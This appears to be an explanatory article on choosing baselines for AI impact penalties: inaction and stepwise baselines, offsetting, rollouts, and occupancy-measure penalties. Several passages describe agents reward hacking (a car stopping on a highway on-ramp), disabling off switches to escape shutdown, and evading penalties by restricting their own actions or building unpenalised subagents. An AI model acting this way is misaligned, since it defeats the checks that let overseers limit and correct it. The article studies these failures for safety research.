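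Driving shows how the two baselines differ. Shah argued that if you compare each driver's latest action with doing nothing, the baseline is a road where the other drivers have all fallen unconscious, there are accidents everywhere, and you are stuck in a huge traffic jam. By that measure, the other drivers have an enormous impact on you merely by continuing to drive. If you instead compare their actions with what you expected, ordinary driving has roughly no impact, while a driver who really did lose consciousness and cause a crash would have a large one.

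Krakovna answered that an inaction baseline could start earlier, so that the other driver never leaves the garage. Shah objected that it isn't clear where a person's inaction should begin, though the start of the run is an obvious choice for an agent in a simulation. Shah also objected that if everyone stays in the garage, the roads in this baseline are always empty, so you would constantly feel the impact of not being able to drive at 120 mph.

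Krakovna's main objection was that a person's expectations, which also describe a hypothetical future, are subjective and hard to elicit. They may not even be well defined, because someone can be surprised by an event and still think they should have seen it coming. Shah agreed that there was no clear way to turn his proposal into code. He had meant it to describe what people would call impactful, and had no strong view on whether it would make a good penalty.

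Where many people already do the job, records of their behavior can partly replace asking people what they expect. For a simulation of cars merging onto a highway, Laidlaw and colleagues trained a base policy to imitate data generated by a standard model of human driving. For a simulated pandemic, they trained one to imitate a mixture of handwritten strategies and strategies that governments had used. Imitation yields typical behavior, which only roughly matches what people expect, but it can be computed.

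Expectations can also adapt to bad behavior. If a robot breaks a glass every week, its owner will come to expect a broken glass, and under this default the robot would no longer be penalized for it. A designer could prevent that by fixing the expectations before the robot arrives, but the default would then slowly go out of date.

### A weaker version of the agent

Alex Turner developed a penalty based on how an action changes the agent's ability to pursue other goals. In a later comment on Krakovna's post *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Vika, 2020), he suggested training a "dumber" policy and using it in place of the no-op. He wrote that the comparison would then include some idea of what normally happens, and that the agent would in effect be improving on the weaker policy.

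A mediocre driver used as the baseline stays on the road most of the time, and nobody has to write its policy by hand or ask people what they expect. Chatbot developers have long done something similar. They first train a language model to imitate good answers, then train it further on a reward learned from people's preferences, with a penalty for drifting from the earlier version.

A less capable policy can still do harm, which makes it a flawed baseline. Suppose the weaker robot learned from the same reward as the stronger one, with points for delivering the box and nothing for the vase. It will also take the short route and break the vase, unless it is too incompetent to find that route. The baseline then includes a broken vase, so the stronger robot can break the vase without being penalized.

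Laidlaw and colleagues got around this in their smallest environment, a grid world in which a robot waters tomatoes. They trained the base policy on the true reward and then made it take a random action 10% of the time, which produced a weak policy trained for the right goal. A designer normally lacks the true reward, so human demonstrations are a more realistic source for the base policy, provided the demonstrators took care not to break things.

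### Does the default have to be safe?

Lindner and colleagues hold that the baseline should represent a safe policy, under which the AI harms neither its environment nor itself. Krakovna had defended a different view the year before, when a reader of her post asked whether the baseline should itself be judged good or bad. The baseline is what ought to happen in some examples, but it includes killing a pedestrian in others.

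Krakovna replied that the baseline is meant to be "what happens by default" and to filter out effects the agent didn't cause, so that the agent has no reason to prevent them. Specifying what should happen usually requires human input for each environment, and impact penalties try to avoid needing that input. She likened doing nothing to never being deployed. If nobody deploys the agent and a person dies, that death isn't part of the agent's impact.

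Suppose a man in the room with the box has a fatal heart attack that the robot could neither cause nor prevent. The default future contains his death, but it is still a good baseline. If the designer replaced it with a "safe" future in which the man survives, the robot would be penalized for his heart attack. The no-op future for the van on the motorway, however, contains a crash that the van would have caused, since nobody would have crashed if it had stayed in the depot. Doing nothing is then no longer like never being deployed, and the default doesn't serve the purpose Krakovna gave it.

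A default can therefore include any amount of harm from other sources, but the agent isn't penalized for any harm it would do by following the default. This is close to what Lindner and colleagues ask for, because their wording rules out harm done by the AI but allows harm from other sources. The remaining disagreement is about how much human input is needed. For a van, somebody has to supply a policy that keeps it on the road, which is the kind of input Krakovna hoped to avoid. This is still less work than listing every harm, since the designer needs only one harmless course of action.

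### Comparing actions or comparing outcomes

With a default policy, the designer can compare the agent's actions with the default's, or compare the results of those actions. Comparing actions takes little computation because it requires only the probability that each policy gives to each action in the current state, without any predictions.

But small differences in action can add up. Suppose a default watchman forgets to lock a gate on 1% of nights and the agent forgets on 2%, and that one unlocked night is enough for the goats to leave for good. On any given night the two behave almost identically. After 100 nights, the probability that the goats are still there is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%, with the default watchman, and $0.98^{100}$, or about 13%, with the agent.

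Laidlaw and colleagues prove that changing the formula cannot fully fix this. For each penalty in a broad family based on differences in action, scaled by any increasing function, they construct an environment where some policy raises the penalized score but does worse than the base policy by the designer's true standard. Their construction also works by doubling a small probability of leaving a good state.

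They study reward hacking, in which an agent scores well on the reward it was given (the proxy) but badly on what the designer wanted (the true reward). In the highway simulation, the proxy was the average speed of all cars. The agent learned to stop its car permanently on the on-ramp, which kept highway traffic fast but left everyone behind it waiting. Because the harm came from the car doing nothing, a no-op default would have been useless.

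They penalize differences in the states a policy visits and the actions it takes there. Let $p_t(s,a)$ be the probability that a policy $\pi$ is in state $s$ and takes action $a$ at step $t$. The occupancy measure is a weighted average of this probability over all steps:

$$\mu_\pi(s,a) = \frac{\sum_{t}\gamma^t\,p_t(s,a)}{\sum_{t}\gamma^t}.$$

This is the share of its time that the policy spends in that state taking that action, with the discount factor $\gamma$ making later steps count for less. The difference from the base policy $\pi_0$ is the chi-squared divergence,

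$$\chi^2 = \sum_{s,a}\frac{\left(\mu_\pi(s,a)-\mu_{\pi_0}(s,a)\right)^2}{\mu_{\pi_0}(s,a)}.$$

The sum divides by the base policy's share of time in each situation, so the same increase adds more when the base policy rarely visits that situation. If the agent raises the share from 50% to 59%, this adds about 0.016 to the sum. Raising it from 1% to 10% adds 0.81, fifty times as much. In large environments nobody can compute the sum directly, so Laidlaw and colleagues estimate it with a second network, trained to distinguish the agent's visits from the base policy's.

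This penalty comes with a guarantee. Let $J(\pi, R)$ be the average true reward of a policy and $J(\pi, \tilde R)$ its average proxy reward, both discounted in the same way. Let $r$ be the correlation between the two rewards in the situations the base policy visits, and let $\sigma_R$ and $\sigma_{\tilde R}$ be their standard deviations there. If $r$ is positive and the agent never enters a situation that the base policy never enters, then

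$$\frac{J(\pi,R)-J(\pi_0,R)}{\sigma_R} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{J(\pi,\tilde R)-J(\pi_0,\tilde R)}{\sigma_{\tilde R}}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

If $r = 0.8$ and the divergence is 0.25, the subtracted term is 0.3. An agent that beats the base policy by 0.45 standard deviations on the proxy then beats it by at least $(0.45-0.3)/0.8$, or about 0.19, on the true reward. If the agent gains only 0.2 on the proxy, the right-hand side is negative and the bound doesn't guarantee an improvement.

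The experiments compared penalties on actions with penalties on visited situations. Each score below is the median true reward from five training runs at the best penalty weight. Both types of penalty used the chi-squared formula. Higher scores are better, and the traffic and insulin scores are in thousands.

| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | Penalty on actions | Penalty on visited states and actions | Trained on the true reward |
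|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.29 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin | −72.6 | −599.0 | −74.8 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.24 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

The most striking result was for insulin, where the action penalty prevented the disaster but left patients slightly worse off than the base policy did. The penalty on visited situations closed about 86% of the gap there to an agent trained on the true reward. Slightly reducing each insulin dose looks harmless as an action, but over time it takes the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. In traffic, the penalty on visited situations had only a small advantage, and a version that compared only states scored −2.18, worse than the action penalty. In the pandemic, neither penalty came close to the best achievable score.

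These scores also come from the best weight, which the researchers could find because they knew the true reward. In traffic, the score fell to −54.35 at a quarter of the best weight. In the insulin task, it was −113.3 at five times the best weight, worse than the base policy.

Laidlaw and colleagues also trained a language model that gives a single response to each prompt. The two kinds of comparison are equivalent for this model because its response leads to no later states. They expected the difference to matter once developers trained such models over several turns or with tools.

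The method heavily penalizes side effects such as breaking a vase, because a careful base policy rarely leads to a broken vase. But it penalizes good situations just as heavily if the base policy never reaches them. If the base policy is to do nothing, the robot never moves and never sees the box on the far side of the room, so delivering the box would carry an infinite penalty. The base policy therefore has to do the job at least occasionally.

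### Matching the default to the task

| Kind of task | Default to try first | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| A robot at rest does a single job, such as moving a box | A no-op at every step | Whether the robot is in anyone's way, or holding something |
| A system gives advice, and its mere existence could change what people do | Never switched on, with a substitute that answers in its place | Whether people would notice the failure and try again |
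| A job with several steps that is harmful to abandon halfway, such as moving a database | Finish or reverse the current step, then do nothing | Whether the script covers every point at which the agent might stop |
| Continuous control, such as driving or giving insulin | A known safe controller | Harms the controller itself does, and situations it wasn't designed for |
| A job that many people already do, with good records | A model of typical human behavior | Whether typical behavior is careful enough |
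| Further training of an agent that already works fairly well | The earlier version, compared by the situations it visits | Faults the earlier version already has, and good results it never reaches |

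## Choosing the moment at which the two futures part

A default policy specifies what the agent does in the hypothetical future, but not when that future splits from the real one. Suppose a robot has been tidying a kitchen for an hour. The designer could compare the kitchen with one in which the robot stood still for the whole hour, or with one in which it tidied exactly as it really did until a second ago and then stood still. Both comparisons use the same default, standing still, but they can give the robot opposite reasons for its next action.

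Let $s_t^{(k)}$ be the state that would hold at step $t$ if the agent had acted as it really did up to step $k$ and had done nothing since. The inaction baseline is $s_t^{(0)}$, where the futures part at the start. The stepwise inaction baseline is $s_t^{(t-1)}$, where they part at the last action. If $I$ again stands for one step of inaction, and $I^t$ for $t$ such steps in a row, then

$$s_t^{(0)} = I^t(s_0), \qquad s_t^{(t-1)} = I(s_{t-1}).$$

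Neither baseline gives the agent a reason to take the diner's sushi, because the diner eats it in the hypothetical future too.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) introduced the stepwise baseline in *Conservative Agency*. They point out that a designer who uses the inaction baseline trusts the processes that were running when the agent arrived to keep the world in good order, while a designer who uses the stepwise baseline trusts those processes to keep adapting to what the agent does. For example, a robot delivers groceries on Monday and the owner cooks them on Tuesday. The dinner departs from the inaction baseline, because without the robot there would have been nothing to cook. It does not depart from Tuesday's stepwise baseline, which already includes the groceries in the kitchen.

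The choice also affects how many times the agent is penalized for the same damage. If a robot breaks a cup at step 5 of 100, the cup differs from the inaction baseline at that step and every later one, so the agent receives 96 penalties. The cup differs from the stepwise baseline only at step 5, so the agent receives one. A penalty weight that suits one baseline will therefore usually be wrong for the other.

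### The vase on the conveyor belt

In their 2018 paper, Krakovna and colleagues also put a vase on a conveyor belt. The vase breaks if it reaches the end, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. The episode lasts 20 steps. Suppose the agent gets a reward of 1, once, for the rescue. Under the inaction baseline it pays 0.1 for each step on which the vase is off the belt, and under the stepwise baseline it pays 0.1 each time it moves the vase. (These amounts are made up, and a vase back on the belt counts as matching the inaction baseline.)

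| What the agent does | Score with the inaction baseline | Score with the stepwise baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the vase on the belt | 0 | 0 |
| Takes it off and keeps it off | 1 − 20 × 0.1 = −1 | 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 |
| Takes it off, then puts it back after two steps | 1 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.8 | 1 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.8 |

With the inaction baseline, the best plan is to rescue the vase, collect the reward and put the vase back on the belt to break. The vase would have broken without the agent, so an intact vase counts as a deviation, and the agent receives a penalty until the vase breaks. Undoing the effects of its own earlier actions to return to the baseline is called offsetting.

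A smaller penalty doesn't help. With a penalty of $c$ per step instead of 0.1, keeping the vase scores $1-20c$ and returning it scores $1-2c$, so returning it is better for every positive $c$. Above $c = 0.5$, the agent doesn't touch the vase at all. With the stepwise baseline, keeping the vase scores $1-c$ and is the best plan for any $c$ between 0 and 1. The agent is penalized for the rescue when it happens. After that, the rescued vase is part of the baseline, so putting it back counts as a new intervention.

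Offsetting also depends on the deviation measure, because it arises only if the measure penalizes the rescue itself. Taking a vase off a belt is reversible, and Krakovna and colleagues found that under some measures that ignore reversible changes, the agent had nothing to offset. But a designer who also wants to discourage reversible changes, such as moving a chair, can't rely on this.

### Effects that arrive late

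The stepwise baseline, which looked like the better choice for a while, is weak because it starts from the state only one step earlier. Krakovna, writing as Vika, gives the example of an agent that drops a vase from a high-rise building. Here we assume that the agent would keep its grip on the vase if it did nothing.

| Step | Real state | Stepwise baseline | What differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, just after the drop | vase falling | vase in the agent's grip | where the vase is |
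| 2 | vase falling | vase falling | nothing |
| 3 | vase broken | vase broken | nothing |

The vase would still have broken if the agent had done nothing at the step before it hit the ground, so the agent is penalized for moving the vase a short way but never for breaking it.

The usual fix is the inaction rollout, a prediction of what will happen from a given state if the agent does nothing more. At every step, the designer makes one rollout from the real state and one from the baseline state, and compares the results. At step 1, the rollout from the real state ends with a broken vase, while the rollout from the baseline state ends with the vase still in the agent's grip. So the agent now receives the penalty for the breakage when it lets go.

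Someone has to decide how far ahead to look. Turner and colleagues compared the two rollouts at a single later step, which is simple but misses anything that happens afterwards. Krakovna and colleagues instead took a weighted average over all later steps, where the comparison $k$ steps ahead has weight $(1-\gamma)\gamma^k$. If the futures are the same until the vase breaks, $n$ steps from now, and then differ by an amount $D$ forever, the penalty is

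$$(1-\gamma)\sum_{k=n}^{\infty}\gamma^k D = \gamma^n D.$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, the agent receives 98% of the full penalty for a vase that breaks in two steps and 37% for one that breaks in a hundred. The agent is therefore penalized less for slow damage than for equally bad fast damage.

Rollouts matter most when the penalty measures what the agent could still do. Turner and colleagues describe an agent that will shut down unless it disables its off switch within two steps. The penalty tracks how much reward the agent could collect if its only goal were to stay on, with one point per step and later points discounted by $\gamma$. If the agent disables the switch immediately, that value is $1/(1-\gamma)$. If it waits one step, it can still disable the switch on the next, so the value is $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$. The difference is 1. With the discount factor used in their experiments, 0.996, the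 full value of staying on is 250, so the penalty for escaping shutdown is 1/250 of that value. In an inaction rollout, the agent takes no further action, so it shuts down in the future where it waited and stays on in the future where it disabled the switch, and the penalty is large.

### What the agent does during a rollout

An inaction rollout assumes that the agent takes its current action and then never acts again. Lindner and colleagues object that this lets the agent jump but leaves out whatever it would do to land. A robot that safely hops over a gap every day would be penalized each time for a crash that happens only in the rollout.

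They suggest a different policy for the rollout from the real state, such as the agent's own current policy, while the rollout from the baseline state continues to use inaction. The robot then lands in the prediction, as it does in reality. But this brings back the repeated penalties that the stepwise baseline was supposed to remove. Suppose the agent's current plan breaks a vase at the tenth step. At each step from the first to the tenth, the rollout of the plan contains a broken vase and the inaction rollout doesn't, so the agent is penalized ten times for one vase.

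Using the agent's policy in both rollouts causes the opposite error. At the tenth step, the measure compares breaking the vase now with pausing for one step and then resuming the plan. If the plan still involves breaking the vase, the pause only delays the breakage by a step, so the agent receives almost no penalty.

Rolling out the agent's own policy is also harder in practice than rolling out inaction, because the designer needs a model of what every action does, not only a prediction of what happens when the agent does nothing.

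### The open door and the red light

Inaction rollouts have a second fault, which Krakovna and colleagues described in 2020 and which changed their minds about the stepwise baseline. In their example, an agent must open the front door of a house to go to the store, and if the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. The agent can close the door behind it, which takes a little time.

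When the agent opens the door, the rollout from the real state contains a broken vase, since an agent that does nothing more won't close the door. The agent is penalized for the vase at that moment. Once the door is open, a broken vase is the default outcome, so the agent receives no further penalty if it walks away. Going back to close the door doesn't cancel the original penalty.

Suppose a difference in the vase costs 1. For the inaction baseline, the table assumes a single comparison at the end of the trip.

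| After opening the door, the agent | Stepwise, only losses count | Stepwise, any change counts | Inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| leaves it open | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| closes it | 1 | 2 | 0 |

With the stepwise baseline, the agent has no reason to close the door. If the measure counts any change, the agent has a reason to leave it open, because saving the vase would depart from what would now happen by default. The inaction baseline compares the outcome with a house where nobody opened the door, so the agent does better by closing it.

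The red-light example from Vika has the same structure but higher stakes. A car has to drive along a straight road from A to B, and once it has accelerated, it keeps its speed unless it brakes. A pedestrian is crossing at a red light along the way. When the car accelerates, the agent immediately receives a penalty for the pedestrian's death, because in the inaction rollout, the car hits the pedestrian. After that, the baseline includes the death, so the agent receives no further penalty for running the light and would probably receive one for stopping.

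This penalty doesn't discourage the agent from hitting the pedestrian once the car is moving. It is also too strong before the car leaves A, because an agent that intends to brake is penalized as much as one that doesn't, so a high enough penalty weight would keep both parked there. The inaction baseline gives the agent a reason to brake because it compares the outcome with one in which the car never left A and the pedestrian reached the other side.

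Stuart Armstrong, whose baseline for a low-impact AI was a world where nobody switched it on, commented that the example shows the need for some understanding of what things mean, since a dead pedestrian is bad but a pigeon flying off the road is fine. Krakovna replied that the baseline should give the agent a reason to undo any delayed effect it has set up, whether on a pedestrian or a pigeon, and that the deviation measure should make the pedestrian count for more.

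### When should an agent undo its own work?

Putting the vase back on the belt and closing the front door are both offsetting. In each case the agent reverses something it did earlier, which brings the world closer to what it would have been without the agent. The designer wants the agent to close the door but not to put the vase back, yet the inaction baseline encourages both actions and the stepwise baseline discourages both.

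Krakovna and colleagues use the purpose of the task to decide which effects the agent should undo. The purpose of the belt task is to keep the vase intact, so the agent should leave that result alone. When an agent is sent to the store, opening the front door is only a means of getting there, so the agent should undo it.

Lindner and colleagues try to turn this into a rule, using a diagram of causes and effects in which one node is the goal state. Whatever the goal state causes is a consequence of the task, and the agent shouldn't interfere with it. The agent may offset any other effect. The rule gives the right answer for both the belt and the door. Getting the vase off the belt causes it to survive, so the agent shouldn't undo that, while being at the store doesn't cause the door to be open, so the agent may close it.

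The rule has trouble with a case raised during Krakovna's 2021 appearance on the podcast AXRP. An agent sets up a nuclear power plant, which also causes some pollution. The agent should clean up the pollution without cutting off the electricity, but the running plant causes both. A diagram of causes doesn't show which effect people want, so someone has to add that information. Lindner and colleagues themselves say that extending the rule to tasks without a distinct goal state remains an open problem.

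### Rewarding the finished task

To remedy this, Krakovna and colleagues proposed in 2020 that the designer branch at the start, allow offsetting, and use the task reward to protect the task's results. The designer would reward the agent in every state where the task remains done, instead of only once for completing it.

Suppose the agent in the belt example earns 1 for each step the vase is off the belt and still loses 0.1 for the deviation. Keeping the vase off for 20 steps scores $20 \times 0.9 = 18$, putting it back after two steps scores 1.8, and doing nothing scores 0, so the agent keeps the vase off the belt. In the door example, the task reward does not depend on the door being open, so the penalty still gives the agent a reason to close it.

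The argument for this is that designers need a general penalty because they can't list everything the agent should leave alone, but specifying any task includes saying what it means for the task to be done. On this view, the original belt reward was a bad one. Krakovna told AXRP that in her first version of the environment, the agent kept moving the vase on and off the belt to collect the reward each time. She fixed that by arranging the belt so that the agent couldn't catch up with a vase it had put back.

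Lindner and colleagues raise three objections.

The first problem is that a state in which the task is done can still contain side effects, and a reward high enough to prevent offsetting may be high enough to make those side effects worthwhile. Suppose the robot can reach the vase three steps sooner by knocking over a lamp. With a reward of 1 per step, the three extra steps are worth 2.7 after the penalty for the vase, while the penalty for breaking the lamp is 2 over the whole episode, so the robot breaks it. With the one-time reward, it would have gained nothing by hurrying. In this example, a smaller reward of between 0.1 and about 0.77 per step would protect both the vase and the lamp, but the designer has to know about the lamp to find the upper limit.

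They also point out that many tasks have no point at which they are complete. An agent that runs a factory or drives a bus collects its reward gradually, and there is no set of states in which the job stays done.

Their third objection is that an agent that goes on earning after it has finished has a reason to avoid being switched off. In the example above, every further step with the vase off the belt is worth 0.9. The penalty can counter this, because escaping a shutdown departs from the inaction future, in which the shutdown went ahead. This works only if the measure counts gains in what the agent can do as well as losses. In the 2018 experiments by Krakovna and colleagues, agents with the inaction baseline disabled their off switch when the measure of options or value counted only losses, and left it alone when the measure counted both gains and losses.

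The remedy is most convincing for small, well-defined jobs. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, asked about an agent that finds a cure for cancer. People who would have died live for decades, and everything they do departs from the future without the agent. To protect all of these effects, the reward would have to describe each one. Krakovna said she wasn't sure how feasible this was and had no good answer to which baseline is right. Lindner and colleagues also call offsetting an unsolved problem and ask for a new baseline.

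### Starting again after each reward

Krakovna's post describes a compromise for designers who can't write such a reward. The futures part at the start, but the designer restarts the baseline from the agent's current state each time the agent receives a task reward.

Rohin Shah's newsletter summary of the post first described this as using the last rewarded state as the baseline. Krakovna corrected it, because that would be a starting-state baseline and would bring interference back. The new hypothetical future only begins at the rewarded state. The designer still applies no-ops from there, so clocks run and diners eat in the baseline too.

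The compromise handles both the belt and door examples. On the belt, the agent takes the vase off, incurs a penalty of 0.1 and receives its reward of 1. The reward restarts the baseline with the vase off the belt, where it will stay if the agent does nothing. Leaving it there adds no further penalty, so the agent's total is 0.9. If the agent puts the vase back after two steps, it departs from the new baseline for the remaining 18 steps and ends with −0.9. In the door example, the agent gets no reward until it reaches the store, so the door stays closed in the baseline for as long as the agent could still close it.

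Restarting the baseline at each reward depends on rewards being rare. Designers often add small rewards for progress to help an agent learn a long task. One such reward, for getting out of the house, would restart the baseline with the door already open. Anything the agent breaks before a reward is also left out of later comparisons. Krakovna therefore adds inaction rollouts at each restart and at the end of the episode, to catch effects that have not happened yet.

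Those rollouts bring back part of the old problem. If the agent is rewarded for the power plant on the day it starts running, the rollout on that day contains years of pollution, and the agent is penalized for all of it. From the next day on, pollution is the default, and the agent has no reason to clean it up. On AXRP, Krakovna called restarting the baseline when the task is complete "a bit hacky".

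The stepwise baseline keeps one technical advantage over both alternatives. It has the Markov property, meaning the designer can compute it from the previous state without knowing how the agent got there. Standard learning algorithms rely on rewards of this kind. To compute the inaction baseline, the designer also needs to know how many steps have passed since the start. Vika suggests either drawing one state at random from the inaction future and using it as the baseline throughout, or computing a single penalty at the start by running the agent's policy and the inaction policy forward for the same random number of steps. The second option requires a complete model of the environment.

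### An agent that would pay to tie its own hands

Armstrong replied to the same post with a different complaint, that the stepwise penalty is time-inconsistent. An agent is time-inconsistent, or dynamically inconsistent, if it would give up some reward now to limit its later choices. Ordinarily, extra options can't hurt an agent that chooses well, because it can ignore them.

The problem occurs when the penalty measures how well the agent could pursue other goals, as Turner's does. In Armstrong's 2020 post *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, the other goal is pressing a red button. A smaller version of his example, with made-up numbers, shows how the inconsistency arises.

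A robot has to fetch a tool that lies six squares along a corridor. One square south of the tool is a red button. The robot has no interest in the button, but the penalty tracks how well it could do if pressing the button were its goal. Pressing it $n$ steps from now is worth $0.9^n$. At the start the button is seven steps away, so the robot's ability is $0.9^7$, or about 0.48. Beside the tool it is one step away, and the ability is 0.9. The stepwise penalty charges the robot for the increase at each step, and over the whole walk the charges add up to

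$$0.9 - 0.9^7 \approx 0.42.$$

Now suppose that before the robot sets off, it can block itself from moving south for seven turns, and that doing so takes no time.

1. With the block in place, the robot couldn't press the button until the eighth turn, because it would have to wait one turn beside the tool. Its ability drops from $0.9^7$ to $0.9^8$, and it pays about 0.05.
2. The robot walks to the tool. On each turn, the comparison is with standing still for that turn. Either way the earliest it could press the button is the eighth turn, because the block holds it up and the distance doesn't. It pays nothing.
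3. The robot waits beside the tool until the block runs out. Doing nothing is the baseline, so it pays nothing for this either.

The robot ends up beside the tool and one step from the button, free to move south, just as it would have without the block. But its penalty is 0.05 instead of 0.42, so it would give up as much as $0.37\beta$ in task reward to block itself from an action it never planned to take.

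An inaction rollout that extends past the seventh turn would detect this trick, since by then the block has expired in both predicted futures and the robot's position matters again. But if the rollout stops at a fixed step, the robot can avoid detection with a longer block. An average over all later steps is harder to evade, because a temporary block eventually expires in the prediction.

Branching at the start doesn't remove the fault. In Armstrong's post, the robot begins eight steps from the red button. With the inaction baseline, it is penalized whenever it is fewer than eight steps from the button. The direct corridor to its goal passes near the button, so the robot takes a long detour. If it could block itself from turning while it walks, it could use the direct corridor without penalty, because it would never be able to reach the button in fewer than eight steps.

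Armstrong's *Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?* traces the inconsistency to what the penalty measures. A penalty on what the agent could achieve depends on which actions the agent has available, so the agent may gain by giving some up. It gains nothing by doing so under a penalty on the number of broken vases, which doesn't depend on its available actions.

A reader questioned whether an agent can have a free action, or one such as breaking its own legs, that isn't part of the model of its environment. The designer can certainly include such actions in the model. The condition of the robot's legs then becomes part of the state, and the agent is an ordinary reward maximizer that follows through on its plans. Armstrong anticipates this in his post and treats the two descriptions as almost equivalent. In the first, the agent takes actions away from its future self. In the second,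 it puts its future self into a state where those actions no longer work. The second description removes the formal inconsistency, but the robot still blocks its own future actions.

### Building a second agent

A more worrying way to use the same loophole is to build another agent, which Armstrong calls a subagent. Under the stepwise baseline, an agent that does nothing receives no penalty, whatever else is happening. So the first robot builds a second one from nearby parts and programs it to stand still for two turns, then pursue the first robot's goals. While the second robot waits, the first could still walk to the red button as quickly as before, so its ability hasn't changed and it receives no penalty for the construction. The first robot then stands still forever, and the second acts without any penalty.

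Inaction rollouts make it harder for a second robot to behave well in the predicted future and badly in the real one, because it would have to tell the two apart. If the first robot does nothing in both the rollout and reality, the second robot has no difference to detect. The prediction then includes whatever the second robot will do, just as it includes the falling vase.

The designer could also branch at the start, but Armstrong finds another gap there. In his example, the first robot's detour takes 28 turns, while a second robot could reach the goal along the direct corridor in nine. The second robot passes the red button, but the penalty measures only what the first robot could do, and the first robot is still eight steps away.

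The trick has limits. If the first robot could shout "go south" and the second would obey, the first could get the button pressed in one turn and would be penalized for that ability. It therefore has to give up some control over the second robot. The second robot isn't completely free either. If the only way to the goal led across the button, the first robot could get the button pressed just by waiting, and its penalty would rise as the second robot approached. A companion post, *Subagents and impact measures*, concludes that subagents let an agent become stronger than a penalty of this kind would allow, but not weaker.

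Adding the second robot's abilities to the penalty would require a definition of a subagent, and Armstrong doubts that there is a good one. A robot's fixed program keeps it from turning south, just as momentum keeps a boulder rolling past the button from doing so. A measure based on the state of the world doesn't need this definition. If the penalty compares the number of broken vases with the number in the inaction baseline, a vase that the second robot breaks counts the same as one that the first robot breaks.

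For measures based on ability, a designer could track hundreds of goals instead of one red button. The second robot would then have to leave the first robot's ability unchanged for every one of them, or nearly so. Armstrong grants that this adds many constraints, but he found ways around the penalty by hand in several small worlds, and he expects a capable agent with far more actions to satisfy more constraints than he could. The agent also doesn't need to bring its penalty down to zero, because the second robot is worth building if it lowers the total at all.

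## Predicting the future that did not happen

Once an agent has acted, nobody can observe what would have happened if it hadn't. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference, and collecting more data doesn't solve it. A designer can run a robot a thousand times, make it do nothing in half of the runs, and learn how often a vase breaks in each half. But a penalty for what the robot did on Tuesday depends on whether the vase that broke that day would have survived if the robot had stood still, and the designer can't learn that from the runs.

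### Where the prediction can come from

With an exact simulator, the designer can copy the current state and run the copy forward with no-ops. Krakovna and colleagues did this in their grid worlds, where the method adds no error. However, their fast way of computing inaction rollouts assumed that each state has only one possible successor. Chance broke that assumption in their off-switch environment, so they had no results for the stepwise baseline there.

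Outside toy worlds, people write simulators, and whatever they leave out becomes an error in the baseline. If a kitchen simulator leaves out the cat and the cat knocks over a glass, the glass still stands in the simulated future, so the robot gets the penalty and has a reason to lock the cat out.

A model can also be learned from past data instead of written by hand. *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) shows how badly a learned model can fail when the data lack a variable. Oberst and Sontag simulated patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and recorded 1,000 of them under a nearly optimal treatment policy. They then hid the patients' blood glucose and diabetes status and fitted a model to the remaining data by counting how often each state followed another. They used this model to find a new treatment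 policy and to predict how the same patients would have done under it.

The model predicted that the new policy would lead to better outcomes than the observed ones, but in the simulator it did much worse than the old policy. About 10% of the patients had died, but the model predicted that they would most likely have survived under the new policy. One of these patients had dangerously low glucose at several points where the new policy would have stopped treatment. The model predicted a quick discharge because most patients whose other three vital signs were normal went home once treatment stopped.

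A third source is the agent's own record of what happened when it did nothing. In their 2020 experiments, Krakovna and colleagues let the agent use past outcomes of the no-op in each state, and assumed that nothing would change where it had no record. The results were similar to those with an exact model. In the sushi restaurant, the agent left the dish alone, while the same agent without a baseline took it in every episode.

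The weak point is the assumption that nothing changes unless the agent acts. Until the agent has paused beside the moving belt, its baseline predicts that the dish will stay still, so the belt's movement counts as the agent's effect. This error shrinks with practice, and these agents had at least 50,000 episodes. It would be harder to correct in a household robot, which rarely meets exactly the same state twice, or in a car, which can't safely do nothing on a motorway to learn what happens.

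In software, a fourth option is to run a second copy. A developer can clone a folder, a database or a whole virtual machine before the agent starts, and apply the default policy to the clone. The clone runs the real code, so nobody has to model it, which makes the method convenient for benchmarks. But the clone doesn't include the outside world, so it misses customers' orders and colleagues' edits, which go to the original.

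The developer could replay those orders and edits in the clone, but some of them are reactions to the agent. For example, a customer may complain about an email that the agent sent. If the clone has a live internet connection, it can also affect the outside world, and its scheduled jobs may charge people's cards a second time. If the developer cuts the connection, any job that waits for a reply from the payment company fails, and the clone no longer matches what would have happened without the agent.

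### The clumsy visitor

Even a perfect model can't predict chance events with certainty. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent whose default is to stay in one spot in a room. A person walks in and, 10% of the time, knocks over a vase. The designer wants the agent to leave the person alone in those cases, and to avoid breaking the vase in the other 90%.

The obvious method is to simulate the baseline future with its own random events. The visitor is then clumsy in 10% of real runs and, independently, in 10% of simulated ones. The two futures disagree about the vase whenever the visitor is clumsy in only one of them, which happens with probability

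$$2 \times 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.18.$$

An agent that does nothing therefore gets a penalty in 18% of runs. It can reduce this to 10% by guarding the vase, because the real vase then always survives and the futures differ only when the simulated visitor is clumsy. So the penalty encourages interference, which the baseline was supposed to prevent.

The incentive reverses with a clumsier visitor. If the visitor breaks the vase 60% of the time, doing nothing leads to disagreement in 48% of runs, guarding the vase in 60%, and smashing it in 40%, so the agent would smash it. Independent draws reward the agent for making the more likely outcome certain, even when that outcome is a broken vase.

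Shared randomness removes the problem. A simulator generates its chance events from a starting number called a seed, and the designer can use the same seed for both futures. The same visitor then trips at the same moment in both, unless the agent intervenes. But if all events draw from one stream of random numbers and the agent's action uses one up, every later event gets a different number, so the visitor needs a separate stream. Krakovna and colleagues say it is unclear how to share randomness outside a simulator.

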